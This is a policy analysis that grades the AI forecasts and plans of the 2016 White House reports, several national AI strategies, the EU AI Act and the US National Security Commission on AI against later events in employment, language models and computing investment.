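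Little of this contradicts the committee's forecast, because Hibbard gave no date for machines that surpass people. He and the committee disagreed about how much general AI would matter and how soon the public should hear about it. His near-term predictions have a mixed record. He expected companies to build machines that converse as well as people do, and he expected people to adopt them as constant companions and become open to manipulation. Millions of people now use AI for conversation and companionship, well ahead of anything the White House reports forecast. He also expected AI to leave many people unemployed "in the near term", which had not happened a decade later.

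### Jobs at risk

The White House economists worried less than Hibbard about unemployment. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, told the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Furman (2016) argued that robotics and AI, though exciting, were still tiny compared with housing, retail, education and health. American productivity growth had slowed from 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 to 1.0 percent in the decade after 2005, and he hoped AI would help reverse the slowdown.

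The economists gave a range of 9 to 47 percent for the share of jobs at risk over the next decade or two, based on two outside studies. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had asked AI experts which occupations machines could feasibly take over, and put the share at 47 percent of American jobs. Researchers for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, looked at tasks instead. Most jobs mix tasks that a machine can do with tasks that it can't, so they expected few jobs to disappear entirely and put the share at 9 percent.

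Shrinking and closing businesses eliminate about 6 percent of American jobs every quarter, as the economists pointed out, and other businesses usually create slightly more. Even if machines took 47 percent of jobs, the higher estimate, at an even pace over ten years, the quarterly loss would rise by only a little over 1 percentage point. The harm would depend on how fast the losses came and whether they hit the same people and towns.

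Neither figure can be graded as a forecast, because both describe what machines might be able to do, and a job can be "at risk" for 20 years without anyone losing it. Anyone who read the 47 percent as a forecast of job losses has been wrong so far, since the United States had over 12 million more payroll jobs in 2025 than at the end of 2016. The MIT task force on the future of work had already concluded in its *2020 Final Report* that automation had not radically disrupted the labor market and that companies had pushed back their technology deadlines.

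The council also described its most quoted figure inconsistently. Using Frey and Osborne's data, it wrote that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of jobs paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of jobs paying more. The title of the accompanying chart also calls these numbers shares of jobs, but its axis labels them as the *median probability* of automation. A median of 83 percent means that half of the low-paid group had a probability at least that high, which doesn't establish what share of the jobs was in danger.

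### The driving jobs

The council made its own estimate for one technology, self-driving vehicles. It picked occupations that consist mostly of driving and used job descriptions and case studies to judge what share of the jobs in each the vehicles could replace or substantially change. School bus driving, for example, got a low share because the drivers also look after children.

| Occupation | Jobs, May 2015 | Share threatened | Jobs threatened |
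|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 80–100% | 1.34–1.68 million |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 20–60% | 165,000–496,000 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 505,560 | 30–40% | 152,000–202,000 |
| Self-employed ride-hailing drivers | 364,000 | 90–100% | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 60–100% | 109,000–181,000 |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 60–100% | 101,000–169,000 |
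| Total | 3,723,930 | | 2.2–3.1 million |

More than half of the total comes from heavy trucks, so the estimate depends mainly on the judgment that truck drivers do little except drive. They also load freight, check their vehicles and deal with customers, and a lower share for them would have reduced the total considerably. The council did note that it had not counted new jobs and that the changes might take "years or decades".

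The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarizes research for reporters, soon dropped these caveats. It told readers that, according to the White House, self-driving vehicles would replace 2 to 3 million drivers over the next 15 years. The council had written "threatened or substantially altered" and had set no deadline. *Stick Shift*, a report by the think tank Center for Global Policy Solutions, forecast a larger loss of more than four million jobs if the transition was rapid.

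Driver employment grew instead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted just over 2 million heavy truck drivers in May 2024, more than a fifth above the 2015 figure, and about a million light truck drivers. Bus and taxi drivers are harder to compare because the bureau has since changed their categories. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but they have not visibly reduced national driver employment. The council's estimate is too vague to grade because "years or decades" sets no deadline. The version with a 15-year deadline runs until 2031 and looks very likely to fail.

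### Which workers AI affected

The economists did predict who would suffer most. They wrote that research suggested AI would keep favoring skilled workers over the next decade, as computers had. The OECD estimated that 44 percent of Americans who hadn't finished high school held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree. The economists predicted that work requiring manual dexterity, creativity, social skills or general knowledge would thrive.

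That decade ended in December 2026, and the forecast was mostly wrong. Dexterity has protected workers, as predicted, but language models are now good at general knowledge and many kinds of creative work. *Working with AI* (2025), by Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, studied 200,000 conversations with the company's chatbot and found that the AI was most applicable to the work of interpreters, writers and customer service staff, and least applicable to physical jobs such as nursing assistant. Pay didn't move as predicted either. In the years after 2020 it rose fastest for the lowest-paid Americans, mostly because employers were short of staff. The White House economists had considered the other possibility in a box on the "end of work", where they mentioned that AI was getting better at translation, basic writing and even composing music, but they labeled that scenario speculative.

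The best evidence of actual job losses concerns young office workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen examined records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its peak. Frey and Osborne had given applications developers a 4 percent chance of automation and heavy truck drivers 79 percent. The 2025 study controlled for shocks to individual companies, but AI may not explain the whole drop, because technology firms had also overhired during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates.

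Other studies find little or no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official pay records. It ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 1 percent two years after ChatGPT appeared. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet spread. But an average across all workers can hide losses among new ones, and Denmark may differ from the United States.

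A 2026 study by Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found that the workers most exposed to AI tended to be better educated and better paid, the opposite of what the 2016 reports expected. Unemployment among them had not risen measurably since late 2022, but there were tentative signs that companies had slowed their hiring of young people into exposed occupations. These findings partly reconcile the American payroll records with the flat national averages, since they are consistent with both. Anthropic sells AI, so independent researchers should repeat the work.

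## National AI strategies of 2017 to 2021 and the arrival of language models

Canada announced the first national AI strategy in March 2017. China followed that July, and several dozen governments had one by the end of 2021. Most governments finished writing theirs before there was much to say about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Britain's strategy of September 2021 and the European Union's draft AI law of the same year came late enough that they can fairly be criticized for missing the technology.

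### What was public, and when

In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models. It processes all the words in a sentence at once, rather than one after another as earlier designs did, and calculates how relevant each word is to the others. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so much larger models became practical. The researchers tested it mainly on translation, such as English to German, so an official who read the paper that summer would have learned mainly about a faster translation method.

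OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019, gave outsiders a reason to expect more. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, yet it could write several coherent paragraphs and could also translate, summarize and answer questions, though not well. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. OpenAI held back the full version until November because it feared misuse, and the decision got enough press that officials could easily have heard of it.

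In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published scaling laws for language models. They found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, fell smoothly as they added parameters, training text or compute. When text and compute were plentiful, loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large had a loss about 16 percent lower. The pattern held across models that differed in size by a factor of more than a million. Before paying for a bigger model, a company could now estimate how much better it would predict text, though not which new skills it would have.

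GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. A user could type a few examples of a task and the model would often continue the pattern without further training. OpenAI was selling access within months. In August 2021, more than 100 researchers, led from Stanford, named such systems "foundation models" and warned that a flaw in one could carry over to every product built on it.

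### What the strategies contained

| Strategy | Newest milestone at the time | Language and general AI | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, March 2017 | None | Neither; C$125 million to train and keep researchers | No provision |
| France, March 2018 | Transformer | Natural language listed among AI's successes; the "Singularity" called a myth | A section on computing for researchers |
| India, June 2018 | Transformer | Software for Indian languages | High resource costs listed as a barrier |
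| Germany, November 2018 | Transformer | Language as a way for people to deal with machines; "strong" AI left out | A cloud platform with expandable capacity |
| United States, June 2019 | GPT-2 | Research on language processing and on general-purpose AI, meaning AGI | Research on better hardware |
| Japan, June 2019 | GPT-2 | Machine translation | Public AI supercomputing |
| South Korea, December 2019 | GPT-2 | Voice assistants for old people living alone | Development of AI chips |
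| United Kingdom, September 2021 | Foundation-models report | One passing mention of "language modelling" | A section of its own and a promised review |

Of the national strategies, Germany's came closest to excluding language models by definition. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) divided AI into a "strong" kind, with intellectual abilities equal to or greater than people's, and a "weak" kind that solves specific problems, and it chose the weak kind. This was a decision about scope, not a forecast. But a language model falls well short of strong AI and isn't built for a specific problem, so it had no obvious place in either category. The omission is understandable, because Google had published BERT, a transformer that engineers could adapt to many language tasks, only a month earlier.

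Germany had a second chance to account for language models when it updated its AI strategy in December 2020, half a year after GPT-3. The update raised planned spending from €3 billion to €5 billion by 2025 and, according to Digital Watch's *Germany updates its AI strategy*, covered research, education, regulation, environmental protection and pandemics. Germany began funding a language-model project, OpenGPT-X, in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT.

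France has the best record of the eight. *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018), a report to the prime minister by a mathematician and member of parliament, recommended a supercomputer that AI researchers could use. The state installed one, Jean Zay, in 2019. In 2022 an international group of researchers used it to train BLOOM, an open-weight language model with 176 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-3. Villani had not predicted language models, but the supercomputer he recommended was general enough to train one.

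The three strategies written in 2019 came after GPT-2 and could have discussed it. The US National Science & Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) had a heading under which it would have fit, because it kept most of the 2016 plan, including a call for research on general-purpose AI. The South Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) opens with an old man who collapsed at 3:40 one morning that May and called "help me" to a smart speaker, which recognized an emergency and triggered a fixed response, alerting the rescue service. This was still a reasonable picture of how language software would be used in 2019, because GPT-2 was fluent but too unreliable to build a service on.

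The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) came out 16 months after GPT-3 and a month after the Stanford report, but its main text mentions neither GPT-3 nor large language models. "Language modelling" appears once, in a list of technologies that had become routine over the past decade. British officials had most of the relevant evidence. They named GLUE and SQuAD, two tests of language understanding, among the challenges that had produced breakthroughs. They called access to computing power "a dominant trend" in the field's progress and worried about the widening gap between big companies and researchers. They also linked to an OpenAI analysis of how fast the compute used in the largest training runs was growing, but only in a sentence about energy use. They took AGI seriously as a distant possibility and wrote at length about the AI that businesses already used, but said little about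 anything in between.

The AI Council, a group of outside advisers to the government, later addressed this gap in a policy paper on foundation models. The paper called for national infrastructure for open research and for access to the most advanced AI on national-security grounds.

### Planning by sector

Most of the strategies began by choosing sectors to focus on. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, picked healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport, as SFLC.in's *Welcome AI!* recounts. In France, Villani picked health, ecology, transport and defence. Officials then asked what each sector lacked, and nearly always concluded that it was data and skilled people.

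Villani called data the usual starting point for any AI strategy. He wanted companies to pool theirs, with the state as a trusted third party, so that the benefits would reach more than a handful of very large firms. British officials cited an estimate that cleaning and preparing data took 80 percent of the time on an AI project, and research showing that employers found 69 percent of AI and data-science vacancies hard to fill. Germany planned at least 100 new AI professorships and "AI trainers" who would contact at least 1,000 companies a year. Japan aimed to give 250,000 people a year a working knowledge of AI by 2025. The Commonwealth's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* listed a lack of expertise and data first among India's barriers, which also included low awareness and weak privacy rules.

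This described the AI of 2018 well. A hospital that wanted software to read chest scans had to gather thousands of labelled scans and hire specialists to train a model, and the finished model could not do any of a bank's work. It therefore made sense to plan for AI one sector at a time.

GPT-3 didn't fit the assumptions behind the national strategies. Its developers had trained it mostly on public web text, so hospital records and government archives mattered much less than the planners had thought. Users could give it a new task in plain English, so a company could try out an application without hiring anyone who knew how to train a model. Compute and the money to pay for it were scarce, and a few companies had most of both. A ministry with separate health and transport teams also had nobody responsible for noticing a product equally useful to a law firm and a school.

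The sector approach still had merit. The British strategy's main example was AlphaFold, a system from the London company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. It does one scientific job and learned from a public database that biologists had built up over decades. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Good data in a single field was worth funding, but the planners wrongly assumed that all valuable AI would come from it.

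### The EU AI Act

A government can move money from one research program to another within a year or two. Rebuilding a law around a new kind of product is much harder, so the European Union suffered most from considering each use of AI separately.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, eleven months after GPT-3. The draft sorted AI systems by "intended purpose", the use intended by the provider (the company that puts a system on the market). It would ban a few purposes and classify others as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams and judging creditworthiness. Providers of high-risk systems would have to check their training data, keep detailed records and allow for human oversight. Most other systems would face few or no new duties. The draft did cover some uses of generative AI. Chatbots would have to disclose that they were machines, and users would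 have to label deepfake images, audio and video, but the labelling rule did not apply to text.

Suppose a small company had used GPT-3 to build a tool for ranking job applicants. Because OpenAI had not intended GPT-3 for any particular purpose, the model itself would not have been high-risk under the draft. The small company would have become the provider of a high-risk system and would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen and could not obtain. OpenAI could have examined the data but would have had no obligations. The draft's implicit forecast that AI would continue to come as products with specific purposes was already wrong when the Commission published it.

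The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, raised the problem of general-purpose systems with the Commission as early as August 2021. In November, Slovenia, which then chaired the talks among member states, proposed an article under which such systems would not be covered by the law merely because a company offered them. France took over the chair in 2022 and instead proposed duties for general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The member states agreed on a version of the French proposal on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, and left the details for the Commission to settle later.

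The European Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted developers of foundation models to identify and reduce risks, register their models and, for models that generate content, publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. In November France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules and asked for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The dispute nearly stopped the law from passing, but negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks.

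Under the final act, every developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also document the model and give information to companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no "systemic risk". Developers of models that do pose a systemic risk, open-source or not, must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. Lawmakers had started by considering what a system was for, but the final act presumes a systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15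 × 10^23 calculations, or about 3% of the threshold.

The rules for general-purpose models, the last major part of the law to be drafted, were among the first to apply. They took effect in August 2025, a year before the date originally set for most of the high-risk duties. The EU has since postponed those duties until at least December 2027. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

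It is hard to show that language models delayed the EU's AI Act. The Act took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force, while the EU's data-protection regulation took more than four years from proposal to adoption. Language models more likely harmed the drafting. Negotiators settled the most contested rules in the final weeks and relied on a threshold for training computation, which becomes less informative as engineers learn to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. The Commission can change the threshold, but it will have to keep updating it as training methods improve.

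Britain had less to revise when language models arrived, because it had left AI to its existing regulators. In 2021, UK government officials argued that AI's harms differed too much between industries for a single law, but admitted that some problems might not be covered by any regulator. They promised a white paper on regulation for early 2022 but did not publish it until March 2023, when they could address foundation models without amending any statute.

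### Whether strategies were meant to predict anything

Defenders can say that the strategies were meant to direct money and should not be judged as forecasts. This defence fits the American plan best, because it set out research that industry was unlikely to do on its own, according to Lewis-Burke Associates' *Trump Administration Publishes Updates to National AI R&D Strategy*. On that reasoning, officials were right to ignore language models, because companies were about to spend far more on them than any science agency could.

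India's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published by NITI Aayog, lacks the financial details needed to direct much money. In his foreword, NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, described the paper as groundwork and wrote that specifics such as execution and financial implications had been "consciously avoided". That is also a good reason not to grade the paper as a forecast.

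Britain's ministers based their strategy of September 2021 on three explicit assumptions about the coming decade. The first was that progress would depend on access to people, data, compute and finance, and that countries would compete fiercely for all four. This was right, though compute has mattered more than its third place in the list suggests. The second, that AI would become mainstream in much of the economy, seems to be coming true well ahead of schedule. The third, that regulation would need to keep pace, is too vague to grade. Officials also expected the next ten years to bring breakthroughs as transformative as deep learning had been, and ChatGPT was released 14 months later. They were right about how much AI would change, but did not notice that language models, which would bring the next big change, were already on sale.

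South Korea's headline numbers are targets. According to the OECD, the government aimed to gain 455 trillion won from AI and to rank third in the world for digital competitiveness by 2030. Both outcomes are still undecided, and the first will be hard to check because nobody can say exactly how much of an economy's growth came from AI. Shin & Kim's *Korean Government Announces National AI Strategy to Bolster the Economy* (2019) reports nine strategies and 100 action plans under those targets, so anyone looking for both successes and failures would find them.

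Computing plans are a fairer test of the defence, because they involve money and the need for them changed quickly. Several governments needed to start again after 2022, which should not have been necessary if the strategies had directed money well.

| Government | Plan before ChatGPT | Revision after 2022 | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$40 million over five years for researchers' computing | National compute strategy, 2024 | C$2 billion |
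| France | Jean Zay supercomputer, 2019 | Expansion of Jean Zay, 2024 | About €40 million |
| India | Shared computing for AI research, proposed in 2020 | More than 10,000 processors, approved in 2024 | About 46 billion rupees |
| Japan | Public AI supercomputer, opened in 2018 | Subsidies to five companies, 2024 | Up to 72.5 billion yen |
| South Korea | Chip research and a regional data centre | 13,000 processors, 2025 | About 1.46 trillion won |
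| United Kingdom | A review of the country's needs | Two AI supercomputers, 2023 | £300 million |

Canada's revision was the largest relative to its original plan, at 50 times the earlier sum. South Korea's comes to roughly $85,000 per processor on the OECD's figures. The country's ministry for small businesses separately obtained 264 of Nvidia's B200 chips for manufacturers and startups to use for free. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office* reported that in December 2025 the government added a target of having a Korean model among the world's ten best by 2026, though whether it succeeds will depend a good deal on which ranking it uses.

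Germany and the United States had less reason to change course. In June 2022 Germany won the right to host Europe's first exascale supercomputer, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, and the roughly €500 million project was under way before ChatGPT. American companies already owned the world's largest AI data centres, and at the start of 2021 Congress had ordered a plan for a shared national research computer, although the pilot that opened in 2024 was much smaller than the $2.6 billion system its planners had asked for.

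These sums overstate the cost of poor foresight, because waiting for better hardware can be sensible. Chips bought in 2018 would have been badly out of date by 2023, and the ones Korea is buying did not exist when it wrote its strategy. It is also too early to know whether the new purchases will be worth the money. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, so none of these governments is spending enough to lead, and some may be overreacting to ChatGPT after underreacting to GPT-3.

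Britain is the clearest case of a government that should have spent sooner. In its 2021 AI strategy, the government wrote that the country's computing infrastructure seemed to lag behind that of the United States, China, Japan and Germany, and promised to publish a review of computing needs within about six months. The main review came out in March 2023. Ministers then promised to fund an exascale machine in Edinburgh, but a new government withdrew the money in August 2024, then restored up to £750 million in June 2025. Dawn, the smaller of the two AI supercomputers funded in 2023, entered service in Cambridge in early 2024. The larger one, Isambard-AI in Bristol, reached full operation in July 2025, almost four years after the strategy was published.

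## The National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

Six months before Britain published its strategy, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) finished a much longer report with the help of people who ran AI work at Google and Microsoft. Congress had created the commission in section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 to advise on developing AI for national security. The subjects Congress assigned, listed in NSCAI's *Preface*, included foreign competition, staffing, ethics and the future evolution of AI.

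Congress and the executive branch nominated 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the group, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other members included a scientist from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the founder of In-Q-Tel, a venture-capital fund that invests for the CIA.

The commissioners began work in the spring of 2019 and sent Congress an initial report that July. Their interim report of November 2019 set out five lines of work, which HSToday listed as research spending, the use of AI in security missions, recruitment and training, the protection of American technology, and cooperation abroad. They sent further recommendations during 2020 and approved the final report on 1 March 2021. It is 756 pages long, by VentureBeat's count, and includes drafts of bills and executive orders.

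The staff consulted hundreds of people in government, business and universities. Bajraktari wrote in *Letter from the Executive Director* that nearly all of the commission's partners agreed that AI was enormously powerful and that the country urgently needed to invest more in it. That agreement is weak evidence, because officials who want bigger budgets and companies that sell AI have reasons to think so anyway.

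### Commissioners with something to sell

Four of the 15 commissioners worked for companies that sold computing services to the government. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services and was about to become Amazon's chief executive, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientist, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google Cloud. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* asked whose values such a group represented. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI startups while chairman without publicly disclosing the investments.

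Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. VentureBeat did not mention any abstention by Catz or Jassy. NSCAI's *Chapter 2* advised the Pentagon to adopt proven commercial AI and to arrange computing and storage in advance from a pool of approved cloud providers. Chapter 11 covered federal support for innovation. Its blueprint, NSCAI (2021), proposed a National Technology Foundation to fund research in AI and seven other fields.

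In December 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, four companies whose employees had served on the commission. The deal shows how much money was at stake for those companies, but the commission did not cause it. The Pentagon had been trying to buy a department-wide cloud for years, and few other American companies could have supplied one.

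In response to the criticism, Horvitz said that the commission had consulted academics and civil-society groups, and that he had stayed out of recommendations on the government's dealings with industry. The commissioners also cited about 15 hours of public meetings and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment as evidence of their openness. Some of that openness was involuntary, because a judge ordered the commission to open its meetings and records after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued it.

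The conflicts bear more on the commission's advice than on its forecasts, which anyone can now compare with events.

### Attacks, chips and staff

Most of the commission's gradable claims appear in the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* and in a cover letter by its two leaders.

| Subject | Claim in 2021 | Evidence by late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | The Defense Department and intelligence agencies must be "AI-ready" by 2025 | The Pentagon introduced a department-wide chatbot in December 2025 but lacked much of the rest | Wrong for the Pentagon; no public basis for grading the agencies |
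| Cyberattack | States, criminals and terrorists will carry out AI-powered attacks | State-backed and criminal hackers both used Anthropic's Claude in 2025 | Right for states and criminals |
| Disinformation | Rivals are using AI to strengthen their campaigns, and the attacks so far are the "tip of the iceberg" | OpenAI reported in 2024 that five covert campaigns had used its models | Right about use, too vague about scale |
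| Biology | Biosecurity must become a top priority | AI companies added safeguards against misuse; no publicly known AI-enabled biological attack | No grade, because it is a recommendation |
| Chips | One plant, 110 miles from China, makes the vast majority of cutting-edge chips | Taiwan still makes most of them, though production has begun in Arizona | Right about dependence |
| Staff | The talent deficit is the greatest obstacle to readiness by 2025 | In late 2023 the Pentagon still had not fully identified its AI workforce | Right about the shortage |
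| Concentration | Only a few big companies and powerful states may be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs | A few American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models | Right |

The forecasts about cyberattacks and disinformation were safe ones. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) said that hackers already had AI-enabled tools and that anyone could download software for making deepfakes. The commissioners gave no dates and no estimate of how common or damaging the attacks would become, so almost any continued use of AI by hackers would have proved the forecasts right. OpenAI judged that none of the five campaigns it exposed had gained a much larger audience by using its models.

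The commissioners were early to worry that AI could help people engineer diseases. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. This precaution shows that the risk was plausible, but not how large it was.

The claim about chips slightly exaggerated a real dependence, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had more than one advanced plant and Samsung made advanced chips in South Korea. The commissioners feared that China might cut off the supply. It has not, so that warning is ungraded. They also made two conditional forecasts, that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if current trends did not change, and that the American military could lose its technical advantage in the same period if it did not adopt AI faster.

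The best forecast in the table is about concentration. Schmidt and Work noticed that the most advanced research needed fast-growing amounts of computing power, even as free software was spreading AI to everyone else. Many national strategies at the time treated data as the main constraint.

### "AI-ready by 2025"

In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies "must be AI-ready" by 2025. This was a target, since the commissioners thought the government was a long way from ready. NSCAI's *Chapter 3* defines readiness for the Pentagon as troops having basic digital literacy and access to the infrastructure and software needed for "ubiquitous AI integration in training, exercises, and operations."

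The Pentagon started from a low base. The commissioners wrote in chapter 2 that most service members used their powerful computers for slides, spreadsheets and email. The Pentagon's inspector general had reported in June 2020 that the department still needed a standard definition of AI and a reliable way to count its AI projects. The commissioners set several intermediate goals, and public documents show what happened to them.

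| Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI teams at every combatant command (the headquarters that run operations) | The Pentagon began sending data and AI teams to all 11 commands in 2021 |
| A design for a joint warfighting network by the end of 2021 | The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding investment in such a network or tracking progress |
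| A digitally literate workforce by 2025 | GAO found in December 2023 that the Pentagon had not fully defined and identified its AI workforce |
| Faster, more flexible buying | GAO found in June 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI |
| Access to AI software by 2025 | In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site with commercial chatbots, to about 3 million people |
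| $8 billion a year for AI research by 2025 | The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI for fiscal year 2025 |

Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021) reported that the spending goal came from a comparison with about $1.5 billion a year at the time. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because AI is often part of a larger weapons program and officials count it in different ways. The commissioners warned that their spending estimates had large margins of error. Even so, a rise from $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion would barely have kept up with inflation.

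The target is graded as wrong, although a lenient grader could argue that GenAI.mil met it with three weeks to spare by giving nearly everyone in the department access to AI software. The definition also required AI to be a routine part of training, exercises and operations, which a chatbot that had just opened could not yet be, and the audits had found gaps in staffing, buying and networks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force, remove obstacles to adopting AI, and enforce data-sharing rules that a previous deputy secretary had issued in May 2021. Those orders would not have been needed if the foundations had already been in place.

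The technology was ready before the Pentagon was, so the miss does not count against the commissioners' technical judgment. They had also correctly named the obstacles, including slow purchasing and a shortage of skilled staff. That shortage got worse in one office in the spring of 2025, when nearly all the staff of the Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists inside the Pentagon, resigned. But the commissioners overestimated how quickly such a large bureaucracy would act on their report. Four years was not much time, since they had themselves pointed out that the Pentagon's budget process had hardly changed since 1961.

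The intelligence agencies keep most of the relevant evidence secret. The commissioners also wanted them to fully automate many tasks by 2030, a deadline that has not yet passed.

### What became law

NSCAI had unusual influence, though this does not mean it forecast well. Congress put several of its early recommendations into the defense act for fiscal year 2021, which became law two months before the commission's final report. The act required the Pentagon's AI office to report to the deputy secretary of defense, authorized a steering committee on emerging technology, and ordered a plan for the shared national research computer. It also authorized subsidies for American chip factories but did not fund them.

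Schmidt and Work had suggested that reviving chip manufacturing would take perhaps $35 billion in federal investment and incentives. In the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress provided $39 billion for factories, along with a tax credit. The act also wrote into law a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation, which does some of what the commissioners wanted from a separate National Technology Foundation. In the defense act for fiscal year 2022, Congress told the Pentagon to set performance goals for AI readiness, as the commission had recommended.

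The commission was only partly responsible for these laws. Chip companies had lobbied for subsidies, and a chip shortage in the car industry had made the problem obvious. Schmidt and Work mentioned in their letter that the shortage had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion. The commission's contribution was clearest on narrower matters, such as who the head of the Pentagon's AI office should report to, because few others were asking for changes there.

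Congress did not adopt the commission's most expensive and unusual ideas, including a technology council led by the vice president and a Digital Service Academy to train civil servants. The commission wanted civilian spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021. By 2024 the government was spending roughly a tenth of the $32 billion target.

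This report does not grade the commission's conditional forecasts about China, because new subsidies and export controls changed some of the trends they were based on. A forecast about the technology itself depended much less on what Congress did.

### Language models and general AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Context*, NSCAI's chapter on the state of the technology, said that recent systems could generate text "almost indistinguishable from human prose" and cited the GPT-3 paper, then nine months old. It added that few people would have predicted this five years earlier. The commission was well ahead of Britain's strategy in recognizing this progress.

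But they did not change their general account of AI accordingly. In another footnote to the same chapter, they wrote that machine learning systems solved only narrow tasks, failed to generalize to related ones and needed large amounts of labelled data. This was true of most AI then in use, but much less true of GPT-3, which had learned from unlabelled text. The main use they foresaw for better language software was real-time translation of less common languages.

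The commission expected research over the next decade to focus on building existing knowledge into AI, finding new ways to learn, and making systems more reliable and general. It also named teamwork between people and machines, running AI directly on small devices, and better reasoning. The forecast runs until 2031, so it can't be fully judged yet, but reasoning has been a major area of progress. However, the biggest gains in the first few years came from training much larger models of the same basic design, which the commission did not list as a research frontier.

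The commission wrote in its discussion of general AI that existing systems had "narrow and deep competencies" that differed fundamentally from human abilities. This is similar to the "broad chasm" described in the 2016 White House report. Neither the executive summary nor the letter from Schmidt and Work mentions general AI or language models.

Lack of expertise can't explain this, because Google and Microsoft each had a commissioner. Google researchers had invented the transformer, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and obtained an exclusive license to GPT-3's underlying technology in September 2020. Language models would have been the obvious choice if the industry members had wanted to exaggerate the importance of their employers' products. They seem to have shared the common view that GPT-3 was impressive but not yet useful for much.

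In September 2020, three organizations concerned with AI risk, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, asked the commission to look further ahead. Their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) recommended that government forecasters pay particular attention to AGI, which might arrive "in coming years or decades", a range too wide to grade. They were more specific about data, writing that many systems relied on large sets of labelled examples but that further innovation could remove the need for them. GPT-3 had already removed that need for language four months earlier, and labelled data has since become much less of a constraint.

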